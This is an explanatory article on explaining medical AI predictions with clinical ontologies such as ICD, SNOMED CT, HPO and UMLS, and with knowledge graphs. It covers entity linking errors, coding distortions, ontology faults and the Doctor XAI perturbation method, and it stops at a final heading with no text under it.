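# Explaining medical AI with clinical ontologies and knowledge graphs, and checking the explanations with experts

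## What clinical ontologies contain and what an explanation claims

Ontology-based explanation methods use medicine's formal vocabularies to express why a medical AI system made a prediction. Hospitals and researchers use medical AI to estimate, from a patient's record, which diseases the patient has or will develop, or how likely the patient is to die or return to hospital. Many of these systems are neural networks, which contain millions of internal numbers that doctors can't interpret. Explainable AI is the wider field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022), in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, trace the need for it back to early "expert systems", when physicians already wanted to know why a program proposed a particular diagnosis or treatment.

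Suppose a model uses the diagnosis codes from a patient's past hospital visits to predict the diagnoses at the next one, and for one patient it ranks sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, highest. A common way to explain this is feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. The doctor receives the inputs with the highest numbers: 276.4 (mixed acid-base disorder, or two or more disturbances of the blood's acidity at once), 518.81 (acute respiratory failure), 584.9 (acute kidney failure) and V58.61 (long-term use of anticoagulants). The list shows which inputs counted most, but not whether the acid-base disorder and the two organ failures are separate warnings or related effects of one infection. It also doesn't show whether the model would have reacted the same way to plain acidosis (276.2), or why anticoagulant use matters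 to the prediction. Medicine already maintains vocabularies that record many of the relations in question.

### Four vocabularies

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began as a list of causes of death, which statisticians adopted in 1893 so that countries could compare their mortality figures. The World Health Organization has maintained it since 1948. Health services now use it to count illnesses as well as deaths, and hospitals in many countries use it for billing. The current revision, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022 and has roughly 17,000 diagnostic categories. Much of the research on explaining medical AI still uses older American versions, because widely used public datasets of hospital records use those codes. *SMI* (2026), a paper on representing medical codes inside AI models, reports 13,193 diagnosis codes in ICD-9-CM, which American hospitals used until 2015,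 and 73,066 in its successor, ICD-10-CM. Much of the increase comes from added detail, such as which side of the body an injury is on.

ICD-9 arranges its codes as a tree. The branch above the acid-base code from the example looks like this, from the bottom up:

- 276.4: mixed acid-base balance disorder
- 276: disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance
- 270–279: other metabolic and immunity disorders
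- 240–279: endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases, and immunity disorders
- the root: all ICD-9 diagnoses

Each step up covers more diseases. Category 276 also includes acidosis and abnormal potassium levels. The block 270–279 adds gout, cystic fibrosis and obesity, and the range 240–279 adds diabetes and thyroid disease. The tree gives every code exactly one place, so related conditions can be far apart. Acute kidney failure is a common cause of disturbed blood acidity, but its code, 584.9, is in the chapter on the genitourinary system, and the two branches meet only at the root.

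ICD is used mainly for statistics and billing. SNOMED CT is used to record care in detail, and it covers symptoms, procedures, body parts, organisms and drugs as well as diseases. It began as a merger of an American terminology with one from the British National Health Service. It is owned by SNOMED International, a non-profit founded in 2007, which has 54 members according to its *Members* page, each a national agency or other government-endorsed body. In December 2025, SNOMED CT had over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million descriptions and 1.33 million relationships (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026, *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*). A concept is a unit of meaning with a numeric identifier, such as 22298006 for a heart attack. Descriptions are the words for a concept. For this one, *Semantic Relations* lists "myocardial infarction (disorder)" as the full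 name and "heart attack" and "MI" as synonyms. Relationships link a concept to others, and a concept can have several parents. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) gives the example of diabetes mellitus, whose two parents are disorder of glucose metabolism and disorder of endocrine system.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is narrower. It lists the abnormal features that a patient can show. For example, it has terms for long slender fingers, a displaced eye lens and a widened aorta, but not for Marfan syndrome, the inherited disorder of connective tissue that can cause them. Peter Robinson and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin launched the HPO in 2008 to help diagnose rare genetic diseases, and an international group now maintains it as part of the Monarch Initiative. By 2024 it held more than 18,000 terms, along with a large companion file that links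 diseases to the features they cause. Software can compare a patient's features with that file and rank the candidate diseases. HPO terms can also have more than one parent. *S4CMDR* (2026), a paper on a catalogue of health-record data, draws HPO and SNOMED CT terms together in one directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links that never lead back to their starting point.

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) connects vocabularies like these. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) first released it in 1990 to help computers handle biomedical language. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The largest, the Metathesaurus, collects names from other vocabularies and gives those with the same meaning a single identifier, so that a program can match an ICD code to a SNOMED CT concept. The Semantic Network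 is a small ontology of about 130 broad types, such as "Disease or Syndrome", and 54 relations between them. The SPECIALIST Lexicon lists over a million words with their spelling variants and inflections, which helps software find medical terms in text. The May 2026 Metathesaurus contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies (NLM, 2026). Each source keeps its own meanings and arrangement rather than being merged into one ontology, so two sources can place the same disease under different parents.

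### Hierarchy, ontology and knowledge graph

A concept hierarchy orders concepts from specific to general with a single kind of link, "is a". In SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics*, for example, viral pneumonia is a pneumonia, and pneumonia is an infectious disease of the lung. The "is a" link is transitive, so viral pneumonia is also an infectious disease of the lung. ICD-9 contains little beyond a hierarchy of this kind.

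An ontology has such a hierarchy at its core, as Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, describe it, and adds other relations together with logical statements, or axioms, that fix what the concepts mean. In SNOMED CT, viral pneumonia also has a "causative agent" link to virus and a "finding site" link to the tissue of the lung. These links belong to the meaning of the concept: every case of viral pneumonia has some virus as its cause. Since SNOMED CT's editors write such statements in a formal logic, a program can work out relations that no editor entered. One of the two parents of diabetes shows how. The ontology defines it as

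Disorder of Endocrine System ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃FindingSite.StructureOfEndocrineSystem

which means: exactly those diseases that have some part of the endocrine (hormone-producing) system as their site. Now suppose an editor adds a new inflammation and states only that it is a disease and that its site is the thyroid. Another part of the ontology already classes the thyroid as an endocrine structure. The new disease therefore meets the definition, and the program files it under disorder of endocrine system without further instruction. *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* gives a similar case, in which a fracture of the humerus counts both as a fracture and as a disorder of the upper arm.

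A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled links represent facts. Each fact is a triple made up of a starting concept, a relation and an end concept. For example, one triple might record that imatinib, a cancer drug, inhibits the BCR-ABL1 protein, and another that this protein causes chronic myeloid leukaemia. Together, these links give a reason to expect the drug to work against the leukaemia. Path explanations consist of such chains. The graph does not need definitions of imatinib or leukaemia, and its links can come from databases, experiments or software that mines published articles. A link in a knowledge graph therefore usually carries a weaker guarantee than a definition in an ontology. For example, "Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia" is true and useful, even though some patients do not respond.

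Researchers often turn an ontology into a knowledge graph by exporting its relations as triples, which loses some of the meaning. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that combined UMLS with language models, mostly to answer medical questions, and found that 88% had converted it into triples. The resulting graphs were commonly called simply "UMLS", although they ranged from 1.75 million to 4.88 million triples. UMLS also labels relations at two levels of detail, with 1,037 specific types from the source vocabularies, such as "has finding site", and 13 coarse ones that NLM assigns, such as "is related to". A doctor can check a chain of specific links against what they know, but a chain that uses only the coarse labels gives them hardly anything to check.

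### What the explanation is about

Some models are readable as built. A risk score that adds two points for age over 75 and three for kidney failure is its own explanation, and Combi and colleagues place decision trees, rule-based models and linear models in the same group, which they call "ante-hoc". A post hoc explanation comes after training, when someone examines a model that was not built to be readable. They may change the inputs and watch the output, or train a simple model, called a surrogate, to copy the complex one and then read the copy. The points in a risk score are the calculation itself, whereas a post hoc explanation is a description of the calculation and can be wrong. Combi and colleagues concede that the border is not always sharp. A decision tree with ten thousand branches, for example, is readable only in principle.

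Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example that an acid-base disorder raised this patient's estimated risk of sepsis. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example that metabolic codes affect its predictions across all patients more than injury codes do. A code that matters little on average can still decide a single case, so neither kind can be inferred from the other. A doctor at the bedside mostly needs local explanations, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the system has more use for global ones.

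In both cases the explanation describes the model, but it is easy to misread as a description of the patient. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn against this in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial introducing a collection of 15 papers. An attribution identifies what contributed to a model's output, but that alone does not establish a cause of the disease or a treatment that would work. If code 276.4 raised the predicted risk of sepsis, correcting the patient's blood acidity would not necessarily prevent sepsis, because the disturbed acidity may be an early result of the infection.

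### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what made the model give its output. Plausibility is how reasonable an expert finds the explanation. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa.

Suppose the sepsis model has learned a shortcut and raises the risk whenever the record contains an order for a lactate test, because doctors order that test when they already suspect sepsis. The explanation "lactate test ordered" is then faithful, but a doctor would think it a poor reason, since the order only reflects a colleague's suspicion. Now suppose a different program searches a knowledge graph and displays a path from the patient's acid-base disorder, through failing circulation, to sepsis. Each link is medically sound and the doctor finds the path convincing, but it played no part in the model's calculation. This explanation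 is plausible but unfaithful, and it does more harm than the first because it leads the doctor to trust a model whose prediction only reflects what the staff already suspected.

An implausible explanation can help developers find a dangerous flaw in a model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one of them, a rule-learning system, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The rule matched the data because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its highest-risk patients home. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule and doctors knew it made no medical sense.

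Explanations that draw on ontologies and knowledge graphs are likely to sound right whatever the model did, because their content comes from medical knowledge that experts have already accepted. A doctor's approval of such an explanation is evidence that its medical content is correct, but a separate test is needed to check whether it matches what the model did.

Stan and colleagues make the same separation more generally. They treat predictive accuracy, faithfulness, plausibility, users' understanding and benefit to patients as different properties, and argue that success on one is a reason to test the others. Each property needs different evidence. Researchers test accuracy by comparing predictions with what happened to patients outside the training data. They test faithfulness by experimenting on the model, for example by deleting the input that the explanation points to and checking whether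 the prediction changes. Experts judge plausibility by reading the explanations. Researchers can test understanding by asking users to predict what the model will do or to spot its mistakes. Benefit to patients is the hardest to show because it requires comparing how patients fare with and without the system.

In practice, an explanation can have one of these properties without the others. One review in the collection covers 51 studies of health professionals who used explanations in medical imaging, and it had to separate how much the professionals liked the explanations from whether their diagnoses improved. Stan and colleagues conclude from it that clearer-seeming output and greater confidence are not sufficient evidence of clinical usefulness. Similarly, they argue that clinicians' high ratings of a language model's written reasoning about thyroid ultrasound findings do not establish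 that the reasoning reveals the computation behind the model's answer.

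## Turning patient records into ontology concepts

Hospital records contain doctors' notes and billing codes, which a program has to turn into ontology concepts before it can look anything up in a knowledge graph. For notes, this task is called entity linking. It affects much of the record, since up to 80% of the information in electronic health records is free text, according to *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025). Even if the graph is correct, an error in this conversion can give the doctor an explanation that makes medical sense but is false about the patient.

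### One phrase, step by step

If a discharge summary says "no history of heart attack", the program first has to find the mention, the text that names a medical concept, here "heart attack". *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) describes a system that matches the text against SNOMED CT's own terms, runs a small language model trained on clinicians' annotations, and looks for phrases that the clinicians marked in earlier notes. Together, these methods found 94–95% of the annotated mentions with exactly the right boundaries.

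The program then lists candidate concepts. Niknam-Shirvan, Loesch and Kennedy, in *An Explainable, Query-Time Latent Semantic Graph View of the OMOP Vocabulary*, show this step for OMOP, a common format for research databases of hospital records, which brings together dozens of vocabularies. "Heart attack" matches dozens of concepts there. Their tool, omop-graph, collects candidates by exact name, by partial match and by similarity of meaning, which it measures by turning phrases into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. It then follows links between equivalent concepts to reach the standard version of each candidate, and drops any that break a rule, such as a procedure when the query calls for a disease. Each remaining candidate gets a score:

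score = relevance − distance penalty + breadth bonus

Relevance combines similarity of meaning and wording. A candidate's penalty grows with the number of steps through the graph, and its bonus with the number of broader concepts above it. For "heart attack", the tool returns myocardial infarction.

In a harder example, the query is a billing description of complex radiation treatment. The closest match by meaning is "Delivery of a fraction of complex radiotherapy on megavoltage machine". The tool then follows a "same as" link to the standard concept, "Megavoltage treatment for complex radiotherapy", which scores 0.715 − 0.030 + 0.020, or about 0.70. A fraction is one session in a course of radiotherapy, so the standard name is slightly less specific than the match. The tool logs every step and every rejected candidate, so a reader can see where a concept came from. The paper includes worked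 examples but no error rate.

Choosing a concept also means choosing a level of detail. SNOMED CT has separate concepts for myocardial infarction, acute myocardial infarction and old myocardial infarction. The words "heart attack" alone support only the general concept, because either of the others would add a fact that nobody recorded. If the record does say whether the infarction is acute or old, the general concept loses that information.

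The words around a mention matter as much as the mention itself. In the example, "no" marks the heart attack as absent and "history of" extends that to the patient's past. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) uses seven labels for such context: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, family history and historical. A single sentence can need several of them, as in one of Stinard's examples, where a patient denies chest pain, has a sister who had a heart attack at 45, and may start a statin if blood lipids stay high. Many systems find these labels and then drop them. OMOP's table of conditions leaves out negated ones, so "no history of heart attack" should not be entered there. Anyone who reads the table later can't tell whether the patient said no or nobody asked.

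Suppose the program gets every step right except the last, and stores "myocardial infarction" without the label "absent". The hospital's model predicts heart failure, and a second program searches a knowledge graph for an explanation. It finds a path in which myocardial infarction damages heart muscle and damaged heart muscle leads to heart failure. Both links are correct, so a cardiologist who checks the medical reasoning will approve the path. But the path starts from a condition the patient doesn't have, and the cardiologist would have to reread the note to discover that.

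*Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, a system that searches a UMLS graph for paths from the concepts in a doctor's note to likely diagnoses and passes those paths to a language model. When a note said "no known drug allergies", the system mistakenly used "drug allergy" as a starting concept and produced a path to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine.

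### How often linking fails

The main public test of SNOMED CT linking began as a competition that ran from December 2023 to March 2024. Six annotators with clinical backgrounds marked 74,808 mentions in 272 discharge notes from a Boston hospital (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025, *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*). The score, intersection over union, divides the number of characters that both the program and the annotators linked to a concept by the number that either linked to it, then averages over concepts. If the annotators marked "CT head" and the program marked only "CT", the program scores 2/7, or 0.29.

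The winner scored 0.42 out of 1, and the median entry 0.26. The annotators' agreement with one another, 0.85, sets a rough ceiling. By 18 October 2026, SNO-PI led the follow-on benchmark with 0.54. These scores understate how well linking works on ordinary text, because rare concepts count as much as common ones. When Songsiritat weighted concepts by how often they occur, SNO-PI's score rose to 0.66. The measure also gives no credit for a closely related concept, so a program that answers "kidney stone" when the annotators chose "staghorn calculus", a large branching kidney stone, gets the same zero as one that names an unrelated disease.

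Songsiritat also tested which step causes the most errors by replacing each one with a perfect version. Choosing perfectly among SNO-PI's existing candidates would raise its score by about 0.30, compared with 0.12 for perfect mention-finding and 0.06 for perfect candidate lists. Rare concepts are the hardest. The annotated notes cover only about 3% of the concepts a program might need, and the competition's winner scored 0.53 on concepts that appeared in its training data and 0.27 on the others.

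To keep the task simple, the test's organisers also told annotators not to mark whether a finding was absent or in the past, so a program that links "no history of heart attack" to myocardial infarction is marked correct. A program can therefore score highly on this benchmark and still make the error in the heart failure example.

Large language models can do the whole task in one step, but they add a new kind of error. They write out a concept's identifier digit by digit instead of picking it from a list, so the identifier may not exist. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave the task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and counted how many of the SNOMED CT codes in the output did not exist. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

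| What the model received | Non-existent codes, share of all codes | Non-existent codes, share of distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| The note, with a request for exact character positions | 12–19% | 19–55% |
| The note, with a request to quote each mention | 11–18% | 25–35% |
| The note and the position of every mention | 14–19% | 34–53% |
| Five candidate concepts for each mention that it found | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% |

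Software can catch most of these codes because the last digit of every SNOMED CT identifier is a checksum, calculated from the other digits, and it was wrong in nearly all the malformed codes. Real codes for the wrong concept are harder to catch. Even when told the position of every mention, the models gave the right code only 30–45% of the time. When they had no candidate list, 3–5% of the distinct codes they gave were ones that SNOMED CT had retired.

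Candidate lists almost eliminated the non-existent codes, but accuracy stayed low, with only 16–20% of the models' links correct. The authors work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing tool. They re-annotated the test notes with that tool and acknowledge that this biases the accuracy scores in its favour. The counts of non-existent codes are more reliable because anyone can look up a code.

Other results suggest that language models choose codes well when the task is narrower. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 33 models picked a code for each of 437 short Brazilian Portuguese expressions from a search engine's results, and 28 of them had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines precision, the share of a program's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. The models did not have to find the expressions in a long note, and the primary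 care classification they used is much smaller than SNOMED CT.

Programs that look only for negation now do well. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital to test whether a program could tell a reported fracture or bleed from one the radiologist had ruled out. GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 of 0.974 with ten examples in its prompt, and smaller models trained on 4,200 labelled reports reached 0.982–0.985. These results come from one hospital group and cover only twelve alert words. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* includes tests on German emergency notes of two models that had not been trained for the task. One of them, GLiNER, found symptoms fairly well but was unreliable on negation.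 The other, from Mistral AI, did much worse on every measure.

Finer distinctions are difficult for people too. In *A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms*, experts almost always agreed on whether a symptom was present or absent, with an agreement score of 0.96 out of 1, but agreement fell to 0.62 when they had five labels to choose from. Stinard found a similar problem in the answer key for 400 questions about patients' records, which in eight cases treated a disease from the "Family History" part of the note as the patient's own.

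### Diagnoses that the notes never name

Entity linking can only find concepts that are written in the text, and the diagnosis itself may be missing. Gao and colleagues measured how often this happens for DR.KNOWS, a system that reads the early parts of a daily progress note and predicts the diagnoses that the doctor lists in the plan at the end. In 1,005 intensive-care notes with human annotations, 48.92% of the correct diagnosis concepts did not appear in the input text. Even a perfect linker would miss these, so the system has to infer them from other concepts, such as fever and cough for pneumonia.

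In 4,815 notes from a second hospital system, in Wisconsin, the figure was under 1%. These notes had no human annotations, so the team produced the "correct" diagnoses with a concept extractor, a program that picks out UMLS concepts from text. An extractor finds only concepts that the text names, so it would miss a diagnosis that takes inference. This way of making the answer key may explain the low figure. The two datasets also differ in other ways, since the Wisconsin notes covered all wards and had more concepts per input (41 against 16).

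The reference labels also affect how well a simple method scores. An extractor that listed every concept in the input found 57% of the correct diagnoses in the intensive-care notes and 90% in the Wisconsin notes. Researchers who compare explanation methods on automatically labelled data can favour the method that most resembles the labelling program.

### What billing codes record

Billing codes are already concepts, but they record what a hospital claimed for a stay, which can differ from what the patient has.

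Under ICD-10-CM coding rules, staff code an earlier condition only if it affected care during the current stay (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*). A patient who had a heart attack ten years ago and comes in for a cataract operation may have no heart code in the record for that stay. A missing code can therefore mean that the patient never had the disease, that nobody recorded it, or that it did not affect this stay, so it does not by itself justify an explanation that cites "no prior heart disease".

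Payment also affects which codes appear. In German hospitals, according to *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, billing coders aim to combine codes for the best payment, and different staff code tumours for medical documentation. Billing rules add another distortion because only the most detailed ICD-10-CM codes, about 72,000 of them, are valid. A coder can't submit a broad category even when that is all the doctor knew.

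Software now proposes many of these codes, but it also makes errors. Dai and colleagues trained a language model on about 100,000 discharge summaries from one Taiwanese hospital. Its F1 was 0.78 in live use there and 0.64 at a second hospital, where it had no further training. Malycha, White and colleagues (2026), in *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*, report an F1 of 0.71 for a tool that they tested on 50,000 hospital stays. Excluding dialysis visits, which are routine and easy to code, lowered F1 to 0.58. The tool got the main diagnosis exactly right in 52% of cases. All but one of the authors hold shares in the company that helped develop the tool, though the results they report are modest.

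Many wrong codes are close to the right one in the hierarchy. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a checking step that looks up a proposed code's siblings, the other codes under the same parent, and reconsiders the choice. This step raised F1 by up to 16 points for Claude Haiku 3, a small and now old model. A sibling error often does little harm to an explanation because the broader category is still correct.

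### Converting ICD-9 to ICD-10

Because many public datasets use ICD-9 and current hospitals use ICD-10, researchers often convert codes between the two. The US government published conversion tables called the General Equivalence Mappings. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* sorts the conversions from ICD-9 into five kinds: codes with an exact equivalent, codes that split into several, several codes that merge into one, codes with no counterpart, and groups in which codes on both sides overlap. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* reports that more than 90% of the entries in the 2009 tables from ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM were only approximate.

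When one old code splits into several new ones, the old code lacks the information needed to choose between them. ICD-9 has no separate codes for a broken left wrist and a broken right wrist, while ICD-10-CM does, so a conversion has to use the code for an unspecified side or pick a side without evidence. Definitions changed too. A heart attack is coded as acute for eight weeks in ICD-9-CM but only four in ICD-10-CM. Six weeks after a heart attack, the same patient has an acute heart attack in ICD-9-CM and an old one in ICD-10-CM, and a conversion table has no information about which patients are past the fourth week.

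National versions of the codes add another step. In *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification*, researchers had to convert 946 German codes to the American version to use a US prediction model on German data. Of these, 721 matched exactly, 119 matched on their first three characters, and someone had to look up the remaining 106 by hand. The official American conversion tables last appeared in 2018, and researchers who converted the codes in the widely used MIMIC hospital database still needed a manual step (*Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification*).

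These losses matter less for patient searches than for explanations about one patient. The paper on phecodes cites a study by Hripcsak and colleagues, which found that converting ICD-9 codes to SNOMED CT had little effect on which patients a search selected. Searches usually work with broad groups, so approximate conversions are good enough. An explanation for one patient depends on individual codes, so a wrong side of the body or a wrong date is noticeable.

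### Faults in the ontology itself

Even when the starting concept is correct, the graph may lack what the explanation needs. In one older set of clinical notes annotated by medical professionals, about 30% of the annotations had no matching UMLS concept. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* excluded these annotations when testing its linker. That is reasonable for measuring a linker, but the resulting accuracy applies only to phrases that have a UMLS concept. The annotators used a 2011 version of UMLS, and coverage has grown since.

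Links can also be missing. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 812 "is a" links that experts had confirmed as missing from versions of SNOMED CT released between 2015 and 2022. One was the link from osteoarthritis of the knee to arthritis of the knee. In the records of about 7 million Americans, a search for knee arthritis found 47,552 patients. With the missing link, it would have found 660,907.

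Hao and colleagues also studied 48 links that were present but wrong. One classed every metabolic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by problems such as liver failure, as a toxic metabolic encephalopathy. A search for toxic metabolic encephalopathy returned 192,904 patients with the faulty link and 68,056 without it. Most faults affect search results less than these two. Adding another missing link, for a type of unsteady walk, would have added only three patients to more than 33,000.

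Nobody knows how many such errors SNOMED CT contains. In one audit, software flagged 3,228 links as possibly missing, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100. If that rate holds for the rest, about 2,900 of the flagged links were missing. A separate method flagged 982 links, and an expert confirmed 118 of a sample of 150 (*Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*). Neither audit estimates the error rate of the whole hierarchy, because the experts checked only links that software had flagged.

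A correct link can also mislead if readers mistake an association for a cause. Yellow-stained fingers and lung cancer are associated because smoking causes both. A path that joins them with "associated with" can look like an explanation, although the stains don't cause the cancer. OMOP mixes links with very different meanings, including equivalence, "is a", part and whole, and clinical relations such as "treats", and some links exist only for vocabulary maintenance. Niknam-Shirvan and colleagues sort them into classes so that a program can treat them differently. For DR.KNOWS, a physician kept 107 of 270 relation types as useful for diagnosis, but one of its paths still ran from "consulting with" to "consultation-action", which isn't useful.

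Coverage is also uneven. Researchers publish less about rare diseases, so graphs built from the literature tend to have fewer links for them, and a missing path to a rare disease is weak evidence against that diagnosis. Gao and colleagues warn that UMLS may also reflect the clinical fields and patient populations its content came from, but they do not measure the effect. Countries and licensed organisations can fill gaps in SNOMED CT by writing their own extensions, which helps most where a national body has the staff to do so.

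Editors retire faulty concepts and usually record why. In the December 2025 edition, Lee and colleagues counted 38,888 concepts retired as duplicates, 32,800 as ambiguous, 9,041 as outdated and 2,545 as erroneous. Editors don't record why they retire links, so users can't look up the reason a link is gone. Before each release, more than 200 automated checks test the files, mainly for technical and structural problems. Expert audits are more likely to find medical errors such as the knee arthritis link.

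SNOMED International publishes a new international edition every month, and the US edition comes out twice a year. By September 2023, editors had fixed 368 of the 812 missing links. One repair placed phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein, an inflammation of a vein in the lower leg, under phlebitis of the tibial vein. A knowledge graph exported from the September 2019 version still lacks that link unless its owner has updated it.

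## Using a disease hierarchy to probe a black-box model

When a patient's record is a list of ICD codes, researchers can use the hierarchy of those codes to run experiments on a prediction model. They remove some of the patient's diagnoses, run the model again and look at how the predictions change. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the approach works even on commercial software whose code they can't see. Choosing what to remove is hard because a long record allows too many combinations to try them all, and removing a single code may change nothing if a closely related code is still there.

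Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020), in *Doctor XAI*, used the ICD-9 hierarchy to make that choice. Their method explains one patient's prediction at a time. They tried it on Doctor AI, a neural network that reads a patient's hospital visits in order and predicts the diagnoses at the next one. The method has five steps:

1. Find the patients in the dataset who most resemble the patient in question. These are the real neighbours.
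2. Make altered copies of the neighbours by removing groups of related codes. These are the synthetic neighbours.
3. Run the model on the altered copies and record its predictions.
4. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions.
5. Follow the patient's own path through the tree and write down its conditions as a rule.

The decision tree is a local surrogate model, meaning it only has to copy the black box's predictions for patients similar to this one. The idea comes from LIME, a widely used explanation method that fits a simple linear model around a single case.

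### How alike two patients are

If a program checks only whether codes are identical, a patient with a broken hand is as far from one with a broken wrist as from one with food poisoning. Panigutti and colleagues therefore start from Wu-Palmer similarity, which compares two codes, a and b, by their positions in the tree:

WuP(a, b) = 2·d(L, R) / (d(a, L) + d(b, L) + 2·d(L, R))

Here L is the most specific category that contains both codes, R is the root of the tree, and d is the number of steps between two points. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the shared category is specific and both codes are close to it.

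Codes 276.1 (low blood sodium) and 276.4 (mixed acid-base disorder) share the category 276, which is one step above each of them and three steps below the root, through 270–279 and 240–279. Their similarity is 6 / (1 + 1 + 6), or 0.75. Diabetes (250.0) and 276.1 share only the broad range 240–279, which is three steps above each of them and one step below the root, so their similarity is 2 / (3 + 3 + 2), or 0.25. Oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet (530.1), meets 276.1 only at the root, so their similarity is 0.

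The similarity measure doesn't include the medical link between kidney failure (584.9) and acid-base disorders (276.4), so their similarity is 0, the same as between kidney failure and a broken wrist.

The method then compares whole visits with a weighted edit distance, the smallest total weight of edits that turns one list of codes into another. Adding or deleting a code has a weight of 1. Replacing one code with another has a weight of 1 minus their similarity, so swapping 276.1 for 276.4 adds 0.25 to the distance. The distance between the visits [276.1, 276.2] and [276.4, 530.1] is 0.25 + 1, or 1.25. Computer scientists designed edit distance for strings of letters, where order matters, but the diagnoses in a visit have no natural order. The visits [276.1, 530.1] and [276.4, 530.1] are 0.25 apart, but if the second lists its codes in reverse, the distance is 2. Sorting the codes first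 would avoid this.

Finally, dynamic time warping compares two patients' whole histories. It lines up their visits in order and can match one visit to several in a row, so two patients with the same course of illness stay close even if one went to hospital more often. The distance between the patients is the sum of the distances between matched visits, using the alignment that makes this sum smallest. Suppose one patient has the visits [276.1] and [530.1], and another has [276.4], [276.4] and [530.1]. The first patient's 276.1 visit matches both of the other's 276.4 visits, at a distance of 0.25 each, and the two 530.1 visits match at a distance of 0, so the total is 0.5.

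### Removing diseases in groups

Doctor XAI alters the records of neighbouring patients rather than the patient's own record. If it altered only the patient's record, every copy might get the same prediction, and the tree would have no contrasting predictions to learn from. Starting from several real patients makes varied predictions more likely.

The paper's worked example is a patient with four visits:

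[276.1, 276.2], [276.4, 530.1], [507, 530], [276.2, 530.19]

The program picks a code at random, say 276.4, and removes every code in the history that has the same digits before the dot. The result is:

[ ], [530.1], [507, 530], [530.19]

Removing every 276 code leaves a patient with no fluid, electrolyte or acid-base disorder, so a change in the prediction reflects the loss of the whole group. The record has seven distinct codes, which allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of codes to keep or remove. Most of these combinations separate codes with nearly the same meaning, for example by removing 530.1 and keeping 530.19. Grouping the codes by category gives three diseases (276, 507 and 530) and only 2³ = 8 combinations.

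Panigutti and colleagues argue that this makes the altered patients more meaningful than random changes do. That is true within a category, but the method can still produce odd patients. In the example, the first visit is now empty. Hospitals assign codes to every stay, so the training data probably contains few empty visits. Removing kidney failure from a record also leaves any acid-base disorder it caused.

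Masking also can't show how the model treats two related diagnoses differently. A doctor may want to know whether plain acidosis (276.2) would have raised the sepsis risk as much as the mixed disorder (276.4) did. Replacing one code with the other would test that. The team considered replacement but chose removal to limit the noise in the tree's training data.

### From altered patients to a rule

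A decision tree needs one row of numbers per patient, so the program has to flatten the sequence of visits. For each code, it adds 0.5 if the code appears in the last visit, 0.25 if it appears in the one before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on. In the example patient, 276.2 appears in the first and fourth visits and gets 0.0625 + 0.5, or 0.5625, while 276.4, from the second visit, gets 0.125. Every pattern of visits gives a different total, so a program can recover the visits from the total.

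The team gives one real rule as an example, for a patient with four visits. One of its conditions concerns code 584.5, acute kidney failure with damage to the kidney's tubules. The patient's value for this code was 0.25, which means it was recorded in the second-to-last visit, and the tree's threshold was 0.12. A diagnosis in the third-to-last visit would give 0.125, just above the threshold, so the condition means that 584.5 appeared at least once in the last three visits.

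Such a rule covers the model's ten highest-ranked predictions together, so it gives a doctor no separate reason for any one of them, such as sepsis. Its conditions also refer to single codes, although the program removed codes in groups. If a neighbour has both 276.2 and 276.4, every altered copy has both or neither. The tree may then use 276.4 as its condition even if the model was responding to 276.2, because the two are interchangeable in much of the tree's training data. The hierarchy affects which patients the tree learns from, but the rule contains no general category such as "acid-base disorder".

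### Does the hierarchy make a better copy?

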